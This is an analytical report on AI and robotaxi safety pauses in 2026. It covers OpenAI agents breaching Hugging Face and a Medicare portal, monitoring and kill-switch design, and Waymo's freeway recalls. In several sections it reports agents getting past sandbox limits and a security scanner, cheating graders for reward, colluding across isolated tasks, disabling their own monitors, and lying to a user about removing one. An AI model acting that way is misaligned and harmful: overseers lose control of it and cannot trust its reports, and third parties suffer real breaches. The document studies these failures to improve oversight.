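OpenAI responded to doubts about GPT-6 Astra's alignment scores by expanding a warning. On several other occasions in 2026, it paused training, testing or internal use of its most capable models. Nearly all the evidence about these pauses comes from OpenAI, which decided what to publish and when, though outside researchers investigated the most serious incident on its premises.

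### A research advance published against instructions

The first pause involved a model that OpenAI had built to work by itself for very long periods. It had already disproved the unit distance conjecture, Paul Erdős's claim about how many pairs in a set of points can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) reports that during limited, monitored internal use, the model often looked for a way around the limits of its sandbox, the closed environment in which a model runs code. Earlier models had stopped at those limits and returned to the user. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not detected the new behavior.

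One of the model's tasks was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a better way to shrink the training adjustments towards the end of a run. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on the public site GitHub, and the model followed those. The sandbox blocked outside access, so the model spent an hour finding a way past the block and then published its result.

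The model's submission was a real advance. Six successive record entries, from 3,030 steps down to 2,890, cited it, including one from Anthropic's Opus 4.7. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the idea and could still use it.

Anyone who looked only at the score would have considered this run a success. The conflicting instructions may explain why the model chose GitHub, but not why it continued after the sandbox blocked it.

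In another task, the model tried to get other systems' successful answers, which were private. A security scanner blocked its first attempt, so it disguised the next one and told the user it was doing so. If it had copied those answers, its high score would have been false, unlike the speedrun result.

OpenAI paused internal use because of incidents like these. It built new evaluations from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI tested these changes by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It then restored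 limited access.

The comparison is rough because OpenAI published no detection rates for the replays, and the model did not necessarily repeat the same misbehaviour in each one. One of the "low-severity" misses was also a near miss of the kind that Dillon and Tinsley studied. The model issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out and did nothing. OpenAI may have rated this as minor because only one machine was at risk. It may instead have done so because nothing happened, which would be a poor reason.

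In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, the blogger thezvi traces the behaviour to OpenAI having trained the model not to give up, which the model also applied to the limits of its sandbox. OpenAI largely agrees that the same persistence made the model useful and led it to take unwanted actions. It is therefore hard to prevent those actions without making the model somewhat less useful.

OpenAI also reported that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since it began restoring access several weeks earlier. On the day of the report, its investigators linked a break-in at another company to agents in separate tests.

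### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models that were taking cybersecurity tests left their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person had directed them to do this; they were looking for test answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The agents obtained some private data from Hugging Face but, according to OpenAI, no data belonging to its own customers. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that thousands of the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, although they were supposed to be working separately.

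OpenAI had several chances to stop the tests earlier. The dates below come from its own account, except for the June alert, which The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* describes.

| Date | What people or monitors noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | Testing and training continued |
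| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about the messages | The evaluation continued |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity brought down an internal service | It opened a security incident, rebuilt the service and resumed the tests |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in | It had not yet connected its agents to the break-in |
| 19 July | A security alert flagged unusual activity | It began stopping the tests |
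| 20–21 July | Investigators connected the agents to Hugging Face | It told Hugging Face and the public |

The outage led to a security incident within a day, while nearly eight weeks passed between the sighting in late May and the end of the tests. Everybody notices the shortfall when a service stops working, but an agent can reach a forbidden site while doing its task without lowering any number on a dashboard, and doing so may even raise its score.

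The delay was also a failure of escalation. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the agents' messages or understand why they mattered. Their repair happened to wipe the messages, and the tests resumed before anyone understood the wider problem. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's blog post of the same day used "should" instead of "could", which is a plainer admission.

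OpenAI had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. They covered many of the largest training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but they did not run on these evaluations. OpenAI confirms this, and its August blog posts say it had concentrated monitoring on the work it "considered the highest-risk", which meant internal deployments and the largest training runs. Some reporters concluded instead that OpenAI had underestimated its models.

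The two explanations may be much the same. A company that expected its models to break out of a hacking test probably would not have run the test unmonitored and with reduced safeguards. But this is an inference, and the company could also have left the test unmonitored because of the expense or by mistake.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may be somewhat optimistic, because the company had used hindsight to make the monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour, at least for the investigation. The estimate is better evidence that the monitors should be turned on than of how well they will detect new kinds of behaviour.

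The test results might also have contained a clue. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22%. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the break-in. Most of the agents had found the expected answer by cheating. Many then carried on for days because they wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they got it.

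Twyman's law suggests that people should look for a fault when a model correctly answers a task that no model has ever solved. In July this check might have come too late, since many of the agents were still working and presumably had not submitted anything. It could have been more useful during training. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the test environment became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had reinforced them. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software obtained the original, submitted it and received a high reward. Cheating like this raises the average reward, so the team could mistake it for learning if they watched only that measure.

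### Two reasons to stop in August

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing any work in which they could run code or use tools to reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had taken a larger step, pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. The pause was apparently over when the post was published, since the post describes it in the past tense, but OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold and remained so on 26 August. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports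 that OpenAI had never before paused parts of AI development over safety concerns, although the company had already interrupted internal use of its long-running model.

OpenAI said it slowed down because of the Hugging Face incident and because early evidence suggested that Astra, which was not involved in the incident, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI came to this conclusion about Astra on 7 August.

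OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its 2025 policy on dangerous capabilities, requires safeguards during the development of any Critical model, even one the company doesn't plan to release. Forlini describes the policy as a commitment to pause development until there has been time to work out further protections. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. OpenAI didn't report in its August posts what each of them decided about Astra.

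Astra's hacking ability was therefore itself a reason to stop. Under the framework, a high enough score on this measure called for action, whereas a higher score on an ordinary measure of capability would have been good news. Because this rule was set in advance, nobody needed to be suspicious of the result to take it seriously.

This also reverses which kind of error is dangerous. If a test overstates a model's hacking ability, the company may pause needlessly, but if it misses some of that ability, training continues with too little protection. Low scores therefore most need a second look. OpenAI was sensible to act when Astra "may" have reached the threshold, because a developer that waits for certainty has to keep training a possibly dangerous model.

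It is hard to tell how much each reason contributed. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but it also said the incident had shown how urgent they were, and its post lists the incident first. The alert that exposed the agents and the finding about Astra were only 19 days apart, so OpenAI itself may not have treated them as separate reasons.

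OpenAI resumed work in stages. Before restarting, each job had to move to an environment with stronger isolation. Jobs that involved tools and a sufficiently capable model also had to have their chain of thought monitored. Safety and alignment work moved first. For the largest run, OpenAI wanted more evidence of alignment from smaller runs, but it did not publish how much would be enough. Astra reached its first users on 3 September, with the restrictions on cybersecurity work described earlier.

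OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used by the models it watches. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) also reports that the company shifted resources towards safety. Experts told Fortune in early August that the computing power for investigating the break-in had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

### Proving that an alarm is false

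The August post also introduced a rule for the most serious alerts. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators. If these find that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

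Under the 30-minute rule, the people who want to continue have to justify doing so, whereas before OpenAI released its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the staff who felt uneasy had to justify holding it back. An unresolved alarm also counts in favour of stopping under the rule.

The difference matters only for alarms that staff can't resolve in time. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 of 100 serious alarms are real. Within half an hour, the teams confirm 2 of the real ones and rule out 80 false ones, leaving 18 unresolved, of which 3 are real. If staff needed proof of danger before acting, they would stop 2 jobs and let 3 real violations continue. Under OpenAI's rule, they would also stop the 18 unresolved jobs, which would catch the 3 remaining violations but interrupt 15 harmless jobs. By the rollback threshold given earlier, the extra pauses are worthwhile if a missed violation does more than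 five times as much damage as a needless pause. After July, OpenAI could easily believe that it did much more damage than that.

Under the rule, a model could keep running for about an hour after monitoring detects a possible problem, even if everyone meets the targets. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes, and the teams then have another 30 minutes to assess it. Staff under pressure to finish a run might also accept a weak reason for calling an alarm false. OpenAI has not published how often it has paused a run under the rule.

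A rule about alarms also doesn't help if a problem fails to trigger one. Forlini points to research, some of it from Anthropic, showing that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its real motives. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company was aware of this and designed its training to make such concealment less likely. The outside investigators, from the testing organisation METR and the safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. According to Axios, researchers believe that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

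### The September pause

On 20 September, an agent in a training run got onto the live internet again. Its task was to search an offline copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) from the Chinese news site 千龙网.

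OpenAI stopped the run. It then decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and announced this on 25 September. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case had assumed the model "could not access the live internet". A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to run. When one of its assumptions fails, it no longer supports any other run that depends on that assumption, which is a good reason to stop all such runs, even those that have caused no trouble.

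OpenAI rated this incident less severe than the earlier ones, and its monitors had worked this time, but the pause was broader than the reinforcement learning pause in August. OpenAI also decided not to restart the affected run, even though the run's training already penalised escapes of this kind. It planned to begin a new run with more alignment measures. ChatGPT and OpenAI's developer services stayed available throughout.

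News reports differed on the cause of the pause. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* associates it with other incidents. Australia's government also learned in September that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare data portal in June. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) notes that OpenAI's incident report links the pause to the separate escape of 20 September. According to TechSpot's headline, a kill switch also failed. If so, spotting the escape within 18 minutes was less useful than it appears, because staff still needed a reliable way to end it.

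OpenAI set two conditions for resuming: confirming that it had closed the gap, and doing more red-teaming (attacking its own systems to find weaknesses). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September) went further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. This extends the logic of the 30-minute rule from a single alarm to a whole run. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledged that they are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power.

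The pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's November post *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company didn't publicly explain the new arrangements until 23 October, when BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that training had restarted without internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published that day, reported that the company had its strongest models attack the new boundaries. The models found new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. These findings are better evidence than a clean result would have been because they show that the models could find such weaknesses, though not how many they missed.

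In November OpenAI introduced a faster way to stop jobs, which its *Control Room* describes as a central system connected to all the company's research workloads. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. In the September incident, 18 minutes passed before a person received the alert, so even with an instant decision, a 35-second stop would have taken up only about 3% of the total time. Detection and judgement account for most of the delay, so automatic stops are likely to save more time than faster manual ones. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI now stops jobs automatically in the most obvious case, when monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet.

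### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

Two days after the pause ended, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol switched off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team while repairing a testing system. Earlier, it had received an instruction not to send messages while it searched Slack, and it treated this as a reason to suppress the alerts. On 6 October, OpenAI discovered that a GPT-6 Astra agent moving a program to a new setup had removed the program's monitor to make the code match a reference version. The agent then falsely told the user that it had not removed the monitor. OpenAI published both cases on 20 October, and ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) summarises them.

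OpenAI suggested that this could be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent follows an ordinary instruction too far, but said it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation".

Some evidence supports the benign reading. Both agents were doing routine coding work, and each had an instruction that a careless reader could take to include the monitor. But both had considered whether to keep the safeguards before weakening them, so they had not simply overlooked them. Over-persistence also doesn't explain the false denial. The agent might have lost track of what it had done, as models sometimes do, or it might have been hiding it. The long-running model had at least told its user that it was getting around a scanner.

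OpenAI is developing evaluations to find out whether its models tend to evade monitoring. A useful evaluation would give agents the same ambiguous instructions in programs with a monitor and in programs with some other optional part, such as a usage counter. Removing both equally often would support the benign reading, while removing the monitor more often would count against it. Two cases can't settle this, although The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had seen several others in which agents launched software with monitoring switched off.

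Whatever the motive, a disabled monitor produces no alerts, like the broken error log in the first section, but here the system being monitored disabled the monitor. The 30-minute rule requires staff to prove that an alarm is false, but nobody has to prove that an absence of alerts means nothing is wrong. Control Room addresses this problem for its own failures, because OpenAI designed it to stop model output if it goes down. A monitor's failure could also trigger a stop if each monitor had to report regularly that it was still running.

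ABC News mentions further investigation, new evaluations and work to make monitors harder to disable, but no pause. OpenAI may have judged that the risk was contained, since the incidents involved internal coding jobs and not another escape. But in its September safety case, OpenAI had also assumed that monitoring would detect any successful escape, and agents that can switch off alerts put that assumption in doubt.

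### How much came before the harm

OpenAI presented the August pause as evidence that it was "pacing model development", and Pachocki argued for tools to coordinate such pacing between companies and countries. The company had given up two weeks of training on its most valuable models. When a much less serious incident followed in September, it received a faster warning and stopped more work. A company that acted only after serious harm would probably have fixed the gap in September and continued working.

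Critics can point out that by the time OpenAI restored access to its long-running model, it had already learned that a persistent model would look for ways out of a sandbox, and had built a monitor for that model's sessions. In roughly the same weeks, it was running hacking tests on other models without chain-of-thought monitoring. It continued those tests after the sighting in late May, the alert in June and the outage in July. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told Fortune that watching agents' logs closely was "101 of agent monitoring".

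The Next Web reports that in May, OpenAI agents coordinated through a public German wiki, much as the agents in the Hugging Face break-in did in July. OpenAI did not disclose the May episode while the break-in was in the news. If its staff knew about the episode when they investigated the break-in, they had a similar case to learn from, but the company has not said whether they used it.

Some of this criticism benefits from hindsight. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many odd reports its teams received in May that turned out not to matter, and a company that stopped work for each one might never finish a training run. This is a reasonable defence of the decision not to stop in late May. It is a much weaker defence of the response to the 27 June alert, because by then OpenAI had seen signs of the same problem twice.

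Anthropic's response suggests that a declared pause is an imperfect measure of caution. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic had argued, a few days before OpenAI's August announcement, that its own safeguards were good enough for it to continue. Yet according to 千龙网, Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused non-essential training.

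Anthropic had also gone back through more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three in which its models had reached real systems outside the test. The affected companies had not noticed until Anthropic told them. Reviewing a random one in twenty runs would have given Anthropic only about a 14% chance of finding any of the three. Random checks work well for estimating how often ordinary gains are false, but finding rare and serious violations requires searching every run.

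Until July, OpenAI mostly stopped work after something had gone wrong outside the company. Its response to the August finding about Astra is the best evidence of caution, because it acted on test results under a policy it had written the year before, and Astra had played no part in the break-in. But OpenAI acted less than three weeks after discovering what its other agents had done, and it is unknown whether Astra's scores alone would have led it to pause training for two weeks.

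## Waymo's freeway pauses in 2026

The robotaxi company Waymo, a sister company of Google, has years of safe use behind it, while OpenAI's research models had little when OpenAI paused them. Over more than 270 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to the company's own analysis. Waymo still stopped driverless freeway rides twice in 2026, both times after its cars drove into lanes closed for construction.

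### The first pause

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles in November 2025, according to CyberGuy's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, lists one incident on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April in which Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars responded to closures.

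On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. According to Waymo, the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. One rider posted that his car sped up "to highway speeds through construction trucks" while police chased it (quoted in SFist, 2026).

The committee restricted freeway driving again on 19 May. Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reports that the pause covered several US markets and that rides on city streets continued. On 8 June, Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. The recall was a software update, and because Waymo owns all the vehicles, no customer had to take one to a dealer. After the update, the cars recognised construction zones better, gave them more priority over other hazards,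 and slowed down when they detected they might be in one.

Waymo told NHTSA that it began to resume freeway operations on 25 June, 37 days after the pause began, but many riders waited longer. Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported the return on 29 July. A day later, Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, wrote that Bay Area freeway rides would be back within days, which would make the pause there about ten weeks long. The June restart may have covered only some cities, or only trips without paying passengers.

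### Eleven more closed lanes

The problem returned in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, and a video of the attempt spread widely.

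Waymo also updated its software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three more cars entered lanes closed off with cones.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways on 11 November. The DMV found an "imminent hazard to public safety", citing repeated entries into zones where construction workers were present (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). It reached that conclusion despite Waymo's earlier corrective actions (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).

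Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets to "evaluate our performance". Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this affected Phoenix, Miami and Austin as well as the Bay Area and Los Angeles County. City rides continued, as did freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel.

Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes two recalls that Waymo filed on 19 November. One covers cars that enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents and was still working on a remedy. The other covers intersections where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions, but something then briefly blocked its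 view of the officer. Waymo had finished the update for this problem on 6 November, before filing the recall. Each recall appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles.

Freeway service had not resumed by 30 November. The DMV has not set a date and wants Waymo to show that its cars can reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

Waymo seems to have been slower to stop in the autumn than in the spring. In May it restricted freeway driving the day after seven cars entered closed lanes. In the autumn it recorded eight incidents over five weeks and chose a software update, and it paused more widely only after the regulator acted. The autumn incidents may have looked less alarming than seven in one day, and Waymo called them "largely isolated incidents". The filings don't show when its staff learned of each one, so we can't tell from them whether Waymo's good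 overall record made it more tolerant.

### Checking whether a fix has worked

A run of days without incidents after a software fix can happen by chance, so it needs checking like any other apparent gain. Eight incidents in 37 days is about one every four or five days. If that rate had not changed, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none for two weeks. Waymo would therefore have needed at least two weeks of normal freeway driving to be fairly sure that its 6 November update had helped, and the update failed within three days.

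Even two weeks would probably have been too short to test a fix, because the incidents came in clusters. Waymo's filings describe at least 24 in 2026, 18 of them on four days. Cars that run the same software are likely to misread the same cones in the same way, so counting the closures they handle correctly is a better test of a fix than counting days without an incident.

The same question has come up on city streets, where NHTSA began in November to examine whether an update Waymo rolled out late in 2025 failed to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

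### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

Fortune reported the 82% figure in November 2026, in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Waymo made the comparison itself, using miles driven through June 2026. Potter notes that Waymo also claims 95% fewer serious crashes.

An earlier paper by Waymo's researchers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), shows how they make such comparisons. It divides the number of Waymo crashes reported to NHTSA by the miles Waymo's cars had driven without a human at the wheel, then compares the result with crash rates for human drivers in the same places, on the same types of road and in the same types of vehicle. This is much fairer than a comparison with the national average, which includes rural roads that Waymo doesn't use.

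Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large. If human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes in the same miles and Waymo had 180, random variation in Waymo's count would leave the true reduction between about 79% and 85%. The human benchmark is a more serious source of doubt, because police never hear about some minor crashes and researchers have to estimate how many are missing.

Outside researchers Philip Koopman and William Widen object to judging safety by crash rates alone. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), they argued that a vehicle without a driver must also enforce its own operating limits and meet legal and ethical constraints. Their paper predates Waymo's latest analysis, but a car that drives through a coned-off work zone fails those requirements even if it hits nobody.

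### What a good average can hide

The closed-lane incidents barely affect the 82% figure. Those in October and November happened after the period it covers, and the eleven in the latest recall would not have changed it anyway because they caused no injuries. They resemble the near misses that Dillon and Tinsley studied, which organisations tend to count as successes.

Eleven harmless entries are also weak evidence that an entry is safe. If each entry had a 24% chance of causing a crash, there would still be a 5% chance of no crashes in all eleven. The true risk could be higher than 24%, because cars that enter the same closure on the same night don't provide independent evidence.

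Very rare hazards may not appear in the record at all. Suppose a hazard occurs at random at a rate of *r* per mile. The probability of driving *n* miles without meeting it is about e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. If Waymo had never met some hazard in 270 million miles, the 95% upper bound on its rate would therefore be

3 / 270 million = 1 in 90 million miles.

A fleet that drove five million miles a week could then meet the hazard about every 18 weeks. Waymo's cars have entered construction closures many times, so closures are not a hazard of this kind, but the calculation shows how little even a huge record can rule out. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, used the same reasoning to calculate that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate was no worse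 than that of human drivers in the United States.

The bound is weaker for freeways because most of Waymo's miles were on other roads. The public could take freeway rides for only about six months before the May pause. If, for illustration, freeways made up 5% of the total, the record would contain 13.5 million freeway miles. A hazard found only on freeways could then occur once every 4.5 million freeway miles and still not have appeared.

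An average can even hide a setting in which the cars are worse than people. Suppose human drivers have the same injury-crash rate on freeways and city streets. If Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes than people in the city but twice as many on freeways, the fleet as a whole would still have about 82% fewer:

0.95 × 0.08 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.176.

Waymo's decision to pause depended on how its cars behave on freeways, and the 82% figure can't show that they behave well there. But nothing suggests that their freeway record is that bad.

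### The case for keeping the cars on freeways

If Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers, a pause can cause injuries as well as prevent them, because some passengers will drive themselves or take a human-driven taxi instead. A regulator can see when a robotaxi enters a work zone but can't identify the people who would have avoided a crash by taking one.

A hypothetical example shows that this objection can be correct. Suppose the fleet drove two million freeway miles in the 40 days that produced the eleven incidents, and human drivers have two injury crashes per million freeway miles. Human drivers would have had four injury crashes over that distance, while Waymo's cars, with 82% fewer, would have had about 0.7. If human drivers drove all those miles instead, there would be about 3.3 more injury crashes. Eleven entries into closed lanes, each with a 24% risk of one, would cause about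 2.6. With these numbers, the pause would do more harm than good, even though 24% is a pessimistic guess.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions, though. If the cars have only 50% fewer crashes than human drivers on freeways, the pause adds 2 crashes instead of 3.3. It also adds fewer if many passengers accept a slower Waymo ride on city streets or don't travel at all. The crashes may also differ in severity, since a car that hits a road crew at freeway speed could kill several people.

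Construction workers have no say in which cars drive through their work zone, whereas passengers can weigh the risks of a robotaxi against those of a taxi. A regulator could reasonably refuse to accept a new danger to workers in exchange for lower risk to passengers, even if the total number of injuries fell. Whether to accept that trade is a moral judgement that crash statistics can't settle.

### Pausing one setting or the whole service

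Waymo and the DMV made the pause less disruptive by limiting it to freeways. Under the rollback threshold given earlier, *R*/(*R*+*L*), a 5% probability of harm justifies a freeway pause if a missed harm (*L*) is 19 times as bad as a needless pause (*R*). Suppose freeways account for 5% of the miles, so that needlessly stopping the whole service is 20 times as bad as needlessly pausing freeway trips. The threshold for stopping the whole service is then 20/(20+19), or about 51%, although doing so would keep no more cars out of closed freeway lanes.

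Pausing service only on freeways makes sense if the fault is confined to freeways, but not otherwise. If the cars have a general weakness with temporary instructions, the pause removes only part of the danger. The cars would avoid closed freeway lanes but still encounter officers directing traffic and stopped school buses, which are mostly on city streets. The pause may remove the worst part of the danger, since speeds are higher on freeways.

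In 2023, California stopped the whole driverless service of Waymo's rival Cruise. That October, a Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom a human driver had just struck. Quartz reported that the car dragged her 20 feet, and The Drive reported that Cruise at first withheld evidence of the dragging. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise halted driverless operations across the country two days later.

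Banning Cruise from one type of road would not have addressed that failure, because Cruise drove mainly on city streets and a car can trap a pedestrian on almost any of them. The withheld evidence was another reason for a full stop, because a regulator that can't trust a company's account of one crash has less reason to trust its safety record or its claim to have fixed the fault. In Waymo's case, the known disputes concern whether its fixes worked, and Waymo disclosed in its own filings the three entries that followed the November update.

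After the Cruise suspension, the company's owner, General Motors, stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024. An estimate of *R* that counted only the loss of a few months of service would therefore have been much too low.

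## Which incidents must be reported, and whether a capability gain counts

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't find out until September. Australia had no rule requiring AI companies to report what their agents had done, whereas Waymo has to report safety defects to its American regulator within days.

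### Who knew about the Medicare breach

The agent's task was harmless. According to a company statement quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), OpenAI had asked it how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The agent ran on an experimental model that OpenAI didn't intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products.

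Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on almost 100 pages of emails and messages that a minister tabled in parliament. It reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then turned to the Medicare portal. The agent ran commands there, took internal files and wrote its own files while still looking for the same data. OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent accessed anyone's medical records.

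| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June, Australian time | The agent broke into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's staff found the email in a daily sweep of the inbox |
| 15 September | They confirmed the vulnerability and told the Australian Signals Directorate |
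| About 19 September | The news reached the prime minister's office |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told the public |

Some of the September dates come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a secondary account that relies on the Guardian.

Nobody seems to have noticed the breach for almost eight weeks. OpenAI discovered it only because it was reviewing old training and test runs after the Hugging Face incident. The company then waited another four weeks to email the agency, using an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. The government took a further nine days to inform the prime minister's office.

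Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had waited four weeks because it wanted to "understand more of the facts" first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). He conceded that it is "better to inform even with partial information". In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI had already apologised for both the breach and its handling of it.

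Waiting for the facts can be sensible because a hasty warning may be wrong, but OpenAI's warning was apparently wrong anyway. In its email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but the statement Gibson quotes, published 18 days later, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. Meanwhile, Services Australia didn't know about a hole in its server that anyone else could have used. Kwon agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI hadn't written to it.

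### What the law required

It isn't clear that OpenAI broke any law, either by the breach or by the delay. Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026) reports that a government inquiry would examine whether prosecutors could charge the company. Unauthorised access to restricted data is an offence in Australia, but in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), the lawyer Blaine Hattie said such offences fit AI agents poorly. An agent can't legally hold intent or knowledge, so a prosecutor would have to prove that the company had them, even though it didn't direct what the agent did. When a journalist asked in November whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it hadn't technically broken the law, Albanese did not answer directly.

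Data-protection rules don't fit well either, because they protect people whose records leak, and this agent broke into a government server and took files and aggregate statistics. Hall (2026), in *Transparency, accountability and data protection*, argues that the breach might have fallen below the British reporting threshold, which she describes as "harm and distress". She prefers the American rule for health records, under which a company must report a breach affecting more than 500 people to the regulator, the people affected and the media within 60 days. A fixed number takes away the company's discretion, but it would have made no difference here if the agent saw no patient records, because the number of people affected would have been zero.

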